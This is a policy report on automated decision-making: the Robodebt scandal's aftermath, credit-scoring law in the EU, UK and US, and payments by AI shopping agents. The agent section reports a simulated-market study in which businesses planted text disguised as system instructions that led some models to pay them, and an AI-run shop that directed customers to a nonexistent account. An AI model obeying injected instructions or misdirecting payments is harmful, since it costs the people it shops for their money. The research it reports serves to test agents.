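| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advise that the law requires actual fortnightly income | Human Services proceeds; the 2015 cabinet proposal leaves out averaging and says that the way of assessing income won't change |
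| December 2016 to January 2017 | Newspapers report false debts; the main body for welfare charities explains the averaging error to the minister | Ministers defend the scheme and attack its critics |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, asks whether averaging is lawful | Social Services supplies a new legal advice that supports averaging, and explains away the 2014 advice with an untrue account |
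| From 2017 | Members of the appeals tribunal cancel debts because averaging can't prove them | Human Services corrects those cases, doesn't appeal, and keeps averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice finds averaging unlawful | Nobody has the draft finalized or acts on it |
| March to September 2019 | Government lawyers, then the Solicitor-General, advise that averaging alone can't prove a debt | The government stops relying on averaging alone in November and concedes a case in the Federal Court |

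In its published response to the Commission, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet counts 220,439 reviews under the program's first online version, before 2017, and 928,751 under later versions. About four in five reviews therefore came after the false debts had become national news.

### Why a simple error lasted

The government's lawyers had identified the error before the scheme began. Holmes found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed that the 2015 proposal no longer needed a change in the law. Officials had the power to stop the program and enough information to justify stopping it, so any explanation has to account for why they didn't.

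Money partly explains why the scheme continued. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this program. The savings depended on doing without officers, so returning to proper checks would have removed the reason for the scheme. Changing the law to permit averaging would have meant changing people's past entitlements, and Parliament would probably have resisted.

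The appeals system should have caught the use of averaged income to establish debts, but it dealt with one person at a time. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so one recipient's successful appeal could not help others. Human Services had a strong incentive to correct individual debts rather than appeal, because a loss might have forced it to change the whole program. It took the same approach in 2019, recalculating Madeleine Masterton's debt as zero after she went to the Federal Court. Later that year, in Deanna Amato's case, the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt.

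The Ombudsman's 2017 report made matters worse. The scheme clearly departed from his office's long-standing guide to good practice in automated decisions, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). But he concluded that the program's rules accurately captured the legal requirements and that it raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. An audit that checks whether a program follows its rules can't find a mistake in the rules, just as the US Treasury's perfect accuracy score can't show that an agency certified the wrong payment.

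The collections also made the program look successful. Someone who paid a false debt because she was frightened or had lost her payslips added as much to the savings as someone who owed the money.

### Who paid and who was held responsible

In May 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected through averaging and cancel the rest. Recipients had already started a class action, which the government settled for A$112 million. The Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had never seen, and two recipients tried to reopen the settlement. They could now argue misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful and harmful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

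The parties agreed on a second settlement in 2025, and the Federal Court approved it on June 23, 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. Because the case never went to trial, no court has ruled on whether any official committed misfeasance.

About 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation, they will receive at most about A$3,500 each on average. Anyone who paid a debt based wholly on averaging can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving further loss. People can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness, but Services Australia doesn't expect those payments to start until mid-2028, according to its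 *New robodebt class action settlement*. The first settlement did not require people to register, and one objector told the court that people harmed by the scheme were unlikely to realize they had to register this time.

The New Daily puts the program's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the total of the unlawful claims and the two settlements, so most of the cost appears to be money that nobody owed. AIhub's 2023 figure, a net cost of A$565 million, predates the second settlement.

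Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry. She accepted that his department should have told him about the potential legal problems. The New Daily (2023) reported that Morrison expressed regret for the scheme's "unintended consequences". Holmes concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who then headed Human Services, knew the cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that Campbell's successor, Renée Leon, had breached the public service law 13 times, including by delaying advice to the minister that averaging was unlawful.

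Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which declined in June 2024 to investigate. NACC's inspector then found that the commission's head had not sufficiently removed himself from the decision despite a conflict of interest, according to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford additional information*. After investigating, NACC (2026) announced in March that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by an independent member of parliament, identifies them as Mark Withnell, who misled Social Services officials about the 2015 cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson, who misled the Ombudsman in 2017. NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, and did not refer anyone for prosecution.

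### Lessons for systems that learn

Robodebt followed a fixed workflow, which puts it at Level 3 of the five-level scale. Its limited autonomy did not make it safe, because a program that misapplies the law repeats the mistake in every case it handles, not just in one officer's cases. The same is true of a learned model that an agency uses for every case.

The old system also shows how an agency could use a learned model safely. It treated a mismatch as a reason to look at a file, whereas Robodebt treated it as proof. A model trained on past cases could probably guess much better than averaging did which fortnights the woman in the example had worked, but its guess still wouldn't be evidence of what she earned, which is what matters in law. Greater accuracy could even make things harder for the people it got wrong, because if 99 of every 100 claims were sound, an official would have less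 reason to believe someone who said hers was wrong.

The way people exposed Robodebt may not work against a learned model. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, could criticize income averaging in an article because the method was simple enough to analyze on paper. One set of payslips was enough to show that it failed for anyone with uneven earnings. A learned model can be wrong about one person and right about nearly everyone else, so an agency could plausibly call any single failure an isolated error. Showing a systematic fault would require investigating a random sample of the model's decisions, and usually only the agency has the records to do that.

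In a submission to the Commission, UNSW Allens Hub (2023) asked that the public be able to see and question the rules behind automated decisions. Publishing the rules would have been enough to expose averaging, but it would help less with a trained model, because few people could learn anything from the millions of numbers inside it. Agencies using such models would also need to publish measured error rates for each type of recipient.

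Cheap software could also restore the collection of pay records, which Robodebt removed. The agency wanted to avoid this work because it took officers' time. A current language model could write to employers, read payslips and enter each fortnight's earnings for an officer to check. The agency's successor, Services Australia, has described possible uses of machine learning for fraud and debt, but iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases* reported that they were a "long, long way" from being ready.

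### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. People would have a clear way to seek review, each system would be explained in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended a body to monitor and audit these systems. In November 2023 the government accepted all the recommendations in full or in principle, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making*.

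Parliament has passed only parts of this. It replaced the appeals tribunal in 2024 and revived a council that advises on how the government makes and reviews its decisions. An amendment to the privacy law, due to take effect in December 2026, requires organizations to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they automate. Australia still has no general law on automated decisions, such as the one that gives Europeans the right to contest some of them. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 that the government had given its Attorney-General the job of developing a framework. By November there was still no date for a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). In September, Chaney introduced her own bill, which would require agencies to tell people about an automated decision,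 explain it and let them ask for a review. Robodebt's recipients could already seek a review, so an explanation might have helped them more than the right to one.

Meanwhile the government has automated other decisions about benefits. A bill on disability support would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which involve discretion or judgment. In aged care, an assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers. Since November 2025, algorithms have used those answers to decide how much home care the government will fund and how urgently. The assessor can't change the result, even if she thinks it is clinically wrong. The Ombudsman concluded in October 2026 that the health department had managed this system unreasonably, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). He didn't test whether the algorithm's decisions were clinically sound, and called for an independent evaluation.

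The ombudsman also found that the department had not carried out the Commission's recommendations on transparency, according to UA.News' *Омбудсман Австралії назвав алгоритм оцінки догляду за літніми несправедливим*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*. The Senate has passed a bill that would let assessors override the aged care assessment tool, but the lower house had not passed it as of July.

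## Credit scoring and the right to a human decision

Unlike Australia's benefits agency, which had to prove that a person owed money, a lender doesn't have to prove anything before it turns an applicant down. As long as it obeys discrimination law, it can refuse anyone whose loan it expects to lose money on, and it uses credit scores to predict which loans those are. Much of the law on credit scores is meant to give refused applicants the reasons for the decision or a review by a person.

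### From repayment records to a cutoff

Lenders and credit reference agencies, which are firms that collect people's repayment records, build a score in roughly four steps.

1. *Past loans.* They collect old loans, what was known about each borrower at the time, and whether the borrower defaulted. A common definition of default is falling three months behind within the first year or two.
2. *Model.* A statistical model gives each characteristic, such as a missed payment, a weight that reflects how often similar borrowers defaulted. The weights add up to the odds that a new applicant will repay. Newer machine-learning models combine the characteristics in more complicated ways.
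3. *Scale.* A formula turns the odds into points. In the example below, every 20 points double the odds of repayment.
4. *Cutoff and price.* The lender picks the lowest score it will accept and may charge lower scores more.

Suppose a lender offers £5,000 for a year. If the borrower repays, the lender earns £250 after paying for its funds and running costs. If she defaults, it loses £3,750 after recovering what it can. With a chance of default p, the expected profit is (1 − p) × 250 − p × 3,750, which is zero when p is 250/4,000, or 6.25 percent. In general, the highest acceptable chance of default is the margin divided by the sum of the margin and the loss.

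| Score | Borrowers who repay for each who defaults | Chance of default | Expected profit per loan | Margin needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 7.5 | 11.8% | −£221 | £500 |
| 600 | 15 | 6.3% | £0 | £250 |
| 620 | 30 | 3.2% | £121 | £125 |
| 640 | 60 | 1.6% | £184 | £62.50 |

The cutoff is therefore 600. Of every 17 applicants who score 580, 15 would repay. The lender refuses all 17, because the two defaults would cost it £7,500 and the 15 good loans would earn only £3,750.

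The lender could instead charge these applicants another £250, or five percentage points of interest. But a higher rate makes repayment harder and drives away the safer applicants, who can borrow elsewhere, so more of the remaining borrowers default. Lenders therefore raise the rate only up to a point and refuse applicants whose risk would require a higher one.

### When a score counts as a decision

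The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that this rule did not apply to it because it only supplied scores and the banks made the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that argument in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some of it as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse turned down her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the CJEU.

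The judges held that "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score. The score also affected OQ significantly, since the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A narrower reading would have left a gap in the law. The agency would have owed no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't have given one because it generally doesn't know how the agency produced the score. So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision.

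The GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In all three cases the person must be able to explain their position, contest the result and have a human intervene. The Court of Justice of the EU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorizes SCHUFA's scoring.

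They also didn't define how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A bank that refuses some high scorers and accepts some low ones could argue that its staff make the decisions. European data protection authorities had anticipated this argument in their 2018 guidelines, which require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result, rather than a token human.

Britain has since moved away from the European rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows firms to make fully automated decisions using most kinds of personal data, provided people can contest them and obtain human intervention.

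### What the refused applicant can find out

The second European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so a general description of the method could hardly have explained the refusal.

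The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), sets out what she was entitled to know. The agency must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be a suitable way to do this. Giving her the algorithm would not be suitable, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

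In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has the same duties whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under the rule that implements the Act, telling applicants that they fell short of the required score isn't enough. The duty to give reasons is part of the statute, so the regulator can't repeal it. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop applying the Act to practices that disadvantage a group unintentionally, but it didn't propose changing this duty.

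Suppose our applicant scored 580 and lost points for three things.

| Reason | Points lost | Score without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed payment last year | 40 | 620 | Approved |
| Cards close to their limits | 25 | 605 | Approved |
| Short credit history | 15 | 595 | Refused |

An American lender could meet its duty by listing the first column. The explanation the CJEU suggested would also include the last two, from which she could learn that paying down her cards would be enough and that, if the missed payment was recorded by mistake, the mistake lost her the loan. The American notice has the advantage that she gets it without a dispute over whether the decision was automated, but it doesn't entitle her to a human reviewer.

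Both kinds of explanation are harder to give for a machine-learning model, because the effect of a missed payment may depend on everything else in the file. Lenders then have to estimate each factor's contribution, as ECB staff do with their forest model. The estimate depends on which reference group the lender compares the applicant with, so changing the group can change which reason ranks first.

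The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers must check their data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Lenders must assign that oversight to trained staff with the authority to act. The Act also gives refused applicants the right to an explanation of the system's role, even if a person made the final decision. This right therefore applies to some banks that the SCHUFA ruling doesn't cover.

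The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed those for credit scoring to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The oldest scoring models may not be covered at all, because guidelines the European Commission published in 2025 appear to exclude some uses of simple regression from the definition of AI.

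### Do automated lenders do better?

The best evidence on defaults comes from *Rise of the Machines*, by Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams. It reports an experiment at an American car lender that randomly assigned applications to its human underwriters or to an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. Humans did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complicated ones. This result, from one lender and one kind of loan, goes against the common advice to automate the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people.

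Better predictions don't necessarily narrow gaps between groups. Andreas Fuster and colleagues compared a traditional model with a machine-learning model on millions of American mortgages from 2009–13. The newer model predicted default somewhat better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to gain from the switch. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson traced part of the problem to less precise scores for minority and low-income applicants, who tend to have shorter credit files. By their estimate, making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the gap in approvals, which no change to the cutoff could do.

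Human lenders can be unfair in other ways. Robert Bartlett and colleagues studied mortgages that government-backed bodies guarantee, where default risk can't justify charging one borrower more than another who is equally risky. Black and Hispanic borrowers still paid, in total, over $450 million a year more. Automated online lenders had similar gaps on one major type of loan and smaller gaps on the other. Sabrina Howell and colleagues found a clearer benefit from automation in American pandemic loans to small businesses, which the government also guaranteed. After banks automated their processing, they lent more often to Black-owned firms.

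Language models pose a different problem because they are not trained on a lender's repayment records. Donald Bowen and colleagues (2024) gave several of them 1,000 real mortgage applications, varying only the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended denying Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white applicants. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval. Telling the models to avoid bias removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

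The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The effect of the instruction is reassuring but equally worrying, because a lender's fairness would depend on a sentence that an employee could delete. Lenders can at least repeat this test easily whenever the model or the prompt changes, whereas nobody can run it on a human loan officer.

All these comparisons have the same limitation. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, so it can't tell when its model is wrong about the applicants it refuses. It can check by approving a random few of them. In the example, lending to 100 applicants who score 580 should cost about £22,000 if the score is right, and less if the score is too harsh.

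### Reviewers who change nothing

The right to a human decision does little to protect applicants if the human approves whatever the program recommends. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in 2025 with 1,400 professionals in banking and human resources in Italy and Germany, who made lending and hiring choices with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated by gender and others from one designed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Participants who got the fair advice made less biased choices, though their own prejudices still affected their decisions. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

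The choices were hypothetical, and a loan officer might take more care with a real customer. But a real officer also has other applications to get through and, like an ECB economist whose overrides became public, is safer agreeing with the program.

People can improve on a model when they have information it lacks. In a field experiment published in 2020, Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta let some business lenders adjust a machine's credit recommendation, and the adjustments reduced credit risk. An applicant who contests a refusal can supply this kind of information, such as proof that a missed payment was the bank's mistake. A reviewer who sees only the score and the file that produced it has no new information to add. A lender could check whether its reviewers are paying attention by giving them cases with planted errors and counting how many they catch.

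### What British firms are doing

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) examines how AI could change retail finance by 2030. Mills wrote it for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. He found the existing rules broadly sound, and no firm asked him to change the regime that makes senior managers personally responsible. He expects staff to move from making each decision toward setting limits and watching results. He warns that human oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack information or trust the model too readily. Firms should therefore specify what reviewers see, when they can intervene and how to record their objections.

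Customers are also wary of AI. The review surveyed more than 5,000 people in April (FCA, 2026). Thirty-six percent said they would use AI that makes recommendations, but only 20 percent would use AI that acts on its own toward goals they set.

The most recent figures on firms come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA. Eighty-six percent of the 196 respondents use AI, up from 75 percent in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of firms and the questions changed between the two surveys, and that most of the detailed results come from 105 fuller responses. Taking part was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes, so firms with little to report may have stayed away.

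Of the firms that gave fuller responses, 80 percent had deployed AI agents, mostly to help people make decisions. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), only 2 percent of respondents had agents with broad autonomy, and fewer than 10 percent had or planned agents that approve outcomes for customers, make trades or start payments.

Those low figures don't mean that people make most lending decisions, because a scorecard that refuses applicants automatically isn't an AI agent. Many lenders were using such scorecards long before agents existed. Mills points out that adding AI to an already automated loan assessment doesn't change the human role. A lender could replace a simple scorecard with a model that nobody can explain and report no increase in autonomy.

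The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice, but the FCA has not proposed new rules. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) summarizes the examples as showing that the FCA wants decisions that firms can explain and human oversight that is more than box-ticking. Some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them, so staff had no clear way to challenge a decision when problems emerged. The FCA is already acting on six of Mills's seven recommendations, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

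Explaining decisions may be the harder demand to meet. Outside suppliers provide 53 percent of the AI systems that firms in the survey rated as highly material, up significantly from 2024. Much like the banks that bought SCHUFA's scores, a lender that buys its scoring model may need the supplier's help to tell an applicant why she was refused.

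## Purchases and payments made by AI agents

People who let an AI agent shop for them may learn what it bought, and from whom, only after it has paid. Legislators and card networks wrote their rules for a person who clicks "buy" or taps a card. According to the IMF note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), most countries require a payment to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder or someone legally entitled to act for them. But an agent told to buy a book once it is available at a good price chooses the seller, the amount and when to buy.

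Davidovic and Tourpe suggest using AI to find and choose goods, and fixed rules to authorize and settle payments. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, which matters less in a product search than in a final payment.

### A purchase under Google's protocol

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses the example of a $199 pair of gold sneakers. If the customer sets a limit of $200 and doesn't want to approve the final basket, the purchase works as follows:

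1. *Instruction.* The customer tells the agent what she wants. It drafts two "open" mandates. One lists the acceptable items, the quantity and the shops, and the other limits the payment by amount, payee and card.
2. *Signature.* An ordinary program, which may not use a language model, shows her both mandates, and she approves them, for example with a fingerprint. They work only with this agent's cryptographic key, so a thief can't use them without it. In the example the open order mandate expires after an hour.
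3. *Basket.* The agent finds the sneakers, and the shop signs a basket with the item, the price and the return policy.
4. *Agent's approval.* The agent signs a "closed" version of each mandate. Both contain a code computed from the basket, so nobody can attach them to a different order.
5. *Payment authorization.* The firm that holds her card details checks the payment against her limits and issues a token for this purchase.
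6. *Checkout.* The shop compares the basket with her list of items. Its payment processor checks the token and charges the card.
7. *Receipts.* The shop signs a receipt for the order and the processor signs one for the payment.

The shop doesn't need to see the $200 limit, which might otherwise tempt it to charge $200. A shop that processes its own payments might still see the limit.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires fixed code for every check. But the agent itself turns its conversation with the shopper into a mandate, and the protocol doesn't specify how. If the agent writes down the wrong shoe model and the shopper approves the screen without noticing, the record proves that she authorized the wrong shoes. The protocol also relies on the shop to compare the basket with the shopper's list. A dishonest shop can skip that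 check, and the mismatch would come to light only in a dispute.

In a dispute, the parties can combine the mandates and receipts to show what each signed. *Agents of Commerce*, an article on the protocol's first version, predicted that the payment processor could use this record to determine who was accountable. The current version supplies the evidence but leaves others to resolve disputes.

### Rival schemes and their volumes

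The rival schemes differ mainly in who vouches for the agent and what kind of money it spends. Visa has agents sign their requests so that shops can tell them from malicious bots, and Visa (2026) announced a directory of agents and merchants it has verified. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token for the agent, and its Verifiable Intent records what the buyer wanted. OpenAI and Stripe, a payment processor, developed a protocol for buying goods inside a ChatGPT conversation and, according to Davidovic and Tourpe, introduced a 4 percent fee on these purchases in early 2026. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, created x402, which needs no card. A website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent pays in a stablecoin, a coin pegged to a currency, usually the dollar. The schemes overlap, since AP2 can carry x402 payments and OpenAI has agreements with both Visa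 and Mastercard.

The card networks have signed up many partners but reported few purchases. In December 2025, Visa had completed "hundreds" of purchases by agents and predicted that millions of consumers would use agents to buy things by the 2026 holiday season, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. By November 2026, Visa's test program included more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets, and over 140 merchants, processors and other firms were joining. Mastercard had enabled Agent Pay for all its American card issuers a year earlier, according to Money.bg's *Visa и Mastercard изграждат платежна инфраструктура*. Mastercard's chief executive said on a 2026 earnings call that volumes were growing every week but were not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

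### How well agents shop

The largest of these experiments in design is *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market by Microsoft researchers. Assistant agents shop for customers, and service agents respond on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. An assistant can search, send messages, receive offers and pay. The main tests used either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional, with five runs of each test.

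Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. An order that misses any of these is worth nothing to her. A complete order is worth twice its average price. If that average is $20, paying $18 leaves her $22 better off with a complete order and $18 worse off with an incomplete one.

The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. When each assistant received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary keyword search, most of the proprietary models still beat a shopper who picks the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores the extras.

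When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o as their assistant, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4 percent with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many the search returned. Gemini contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

Every model favored the first offer, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, but it still chose the first contractor's offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Taking the first offer is harmless when all the offers are equally good, so the choice rates alone don't show how much customers lose. Customers' losses when search results are longer are better evidence, because the first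 reply then more often comes from a poor match. A market of such assistants would reward businesses more for fast replies than for low prices.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses lie in their descriptions. Some claimed false awards or invented reviews, some spread fear about rivals, and others included text disguised as system instructions telling assistants to choose them. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. The disguised instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. Gemini resisted most of the lies but was vulnerable to the strongest disguised instructions in the restaurant market.

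These models date from 2024 and 2025. In November 2026, Visa published results for 22 models on a test of a different skill, finding out through conversation what a customer needs before choosing a television or a laptop. The models passed 57.2 percent of attempts, ranging from 28.9 percent for the worst model to 82.2 percent for the best. In 54 percent of the failed attempts the model bought something, so almost a quarter of all attempts ended in a purchase that was wrong or that the model hadn't learned enough to justify. Visa sells services meant to make agents trustworthy, so it gains if people worry about agents. But the public can partly check the test by trying it and watching recordings of the models' attempts.

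AI agents can also make mistakes when selling. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude sold some goods below cost, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

### Who pays for the wrong shoes

Suppose a customer tells her agent to spend up to $200 on a particular pair of running shoes. The agent orders the wrong model for $180 from a fraudulent shop, which sends a counterfeit.

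Her rights depend first on whether she authorized the payment. If a thief had used her card, American law would cap her loss at $50 on a credit card, and European law would normally cap it at €50. But she gave the agent her card and it stayed within her limit, so her bank would probably treat the payment as authorized. She might be liable even if the agent had overspent. The official commentary on the American debit card rules says that a consumer who lets someone use her card is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority she gave, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments.

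A shopper can still dispute a purchase made by her AI agent if the seller didn't deliver the goods as agreed. With an American credit card, she has a legal right to do so if she writes to the issuer within 60 days of the statement. US federal rules on debit cards and the European Union's payment rules give her no such right, so she relies on the card networks' own rules for reversing payments, which usually make the shop's bank return the money. If the shop has disappeared, its bank bears the loss.

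| How the agent paid | Fraudulent shop sends a counterfeit | Honest shop sends the wrong model that the agent ordered |
|---|---|---|
| American credit card | Usually the shop's bank, by law and network rules | Customer, unless the shop accepts returns |
| American debit card | Usually the shop's bank, by network rules | Customer, unless the shop accepts returns |
| European card | Usually the shop's bank, by network rules | Shop, if she returns the shoes within 14 days |
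| Bank transfer | Usually the customer | As for a card in the same country |
| Stablecoin | Customer | As for a card in the same country, if she can enforce it |

A card protects her better against fraud by the shop than against a mistake by her own agent, because a shop that sends exactly what the agent ordered has delivered as agreed. The 14-day right in the table comes from European consumer law, which lets people return most online purchases without giving a reason.

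The rules don't settle several points:

- *Whether software can have authority.* American definitions of an unauthorized payment refer to a "person" who lacked authority. Nearly every state has adopted a law under which software can form a contract that no human reviewed. That probably binds her to the shop, but it doesn't tell her bank how to classify the payment.
- *What she approved.* For most online payments, EU rules require a security check tied to a specific amount and payee. A mandate with a ceiling and a choice of shops doesn't fit that neatly.
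- *What the agent's provider owes her.* The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from December 2026, cover software, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data. A bad purchase doesn't count, so her claim depends largely on the provider's terms.

A card dispute normally involves the customer, her bank, the shop and the shop's bank. Money.bg notes that the AI platform is now a fifth party. Davidovic and Tourpe also consider liability unresolved, because one general mandate may cover many payments that the customer never individually approved.

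Under AP2, a record that the basket didn't match her list would help her in a dispute with the shop. A list of allowed payees would help more, because the firm holding her card would have refused to pay an unknown shop. But an agent limited to five familiar shops can't search the whole market, and small new shops would struggle to get onto anyone's list.

### Deposits that move by themselves

An AI agent trusted to make purchases could also manage savings. Many people leave money in accounts that pay almost nothing, which gives banks a cheap source of funds. Lex's newsletter article *AI* estimates that about $23 trillion of the world's $70 trillion in consumer deposits is in checking accounts with near-zero rates, while the best American online savings accounts have paid over 4 percent. *The AI prompt that could wipe out banks' net interest income*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues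 that customers can get a better return on their idle cash just by asking an AI model.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits, $60 billion of it in accounts that pay no interest. If customers holding 15 percent of that $60 billion use AI agents that demand 3.5 percent interest, the bank has to pay 3.5 percent on another $9 billion or borrow the same amount elsewhere at a similar rate. That costs about $315 million a year, or 0.3 percent of its deposits. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* estimates that banks' interest margins could shrink by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points if 10 to 20 percent of consumers used such agents.

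Cheap deposits also protect banks when rates rise. The economists Itamar Drechsler, Alexi Savov and Philipp Schnabl showed that American banks could hold long-term loans with little risk from higher rates, because the rates they paid depositors barely moved. If agents demanded the market rate within a day, a bank holding old 3 percent mortgages would lose money as soon as the policy rate rose well above 3 percent. Silicon Valley Bank had a similar mismatch between its long-term assets and its deposits before its depositors ran.

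Faster switching would help a central bank by passing changes in its policy rate on to savers sooner. But it would also make estimates of how the economy responds to those changes out of date, because they come from decades in which most savers left their money where it was.

The heads of PNC, U.S. Bank and other large American banks played down AI's threat to their deposits in June 2026, according to CeFPro's *Bank Chiefs Dismiss AI Threat to Deposits* (2026). PNC's Bill Demchak expected open banking, which lets customers share their account data with other firms, to matter more. Bank chiefs have reason to reassure investors, and McKinsey, a consultancy, has reason to alarm banks. Customers may still be slow to move their deposits, because opening an account takes identity checks and many people want their wages and bills in one place.

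Yu'e Bao, a Chinese money-market fund that people could use from a payment app, is a partial precedent. It launched in 2013 and became the world's largest money-market fund within four years. Regulators were holding Chinese deposit rates unusually low at the time, so savers gained a lot by switching. The fund's growth suggests that savers move their money when switching takes one tap and the gap in rates is wide.

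American law restricts weakly capitalized banks from taking deposits through brokers, because such deposits tend to move to banks that pay higher rates. An AI agent that places savings for thousands of customers does much the same job as a broker, but it is unclear whether the rules cover it.

### Stablecoins or bank deposits

Money that moves from one bank to another stays in the banking system, but agents might hold stablecoins instead of bank deposits. An agent needs only a cryptographic key to control a stablecoin wallet, while a bank account needs a person or company as its legal owner. Stablecoins also suit very small payments. American processors commonly charge about 30 cents plus a percentage for an online card payment, which makes it impractical to charge one cent for a web page by card.

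| Money | Who owes the holder | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenized deposit (a bank deposit recorded on a programmable ledger) | A bank | Bank regulation and deposit insurance | Bank failure, above the insurance limit |
| Regulated stablecoin | A private issuer | Reserves, such as Treasury bills | Loses its value if the reserves are poor |
| Central bank money on such a ledger | The central bank | The central bank can't run out of it | Still mostly experimental, and for banks only |

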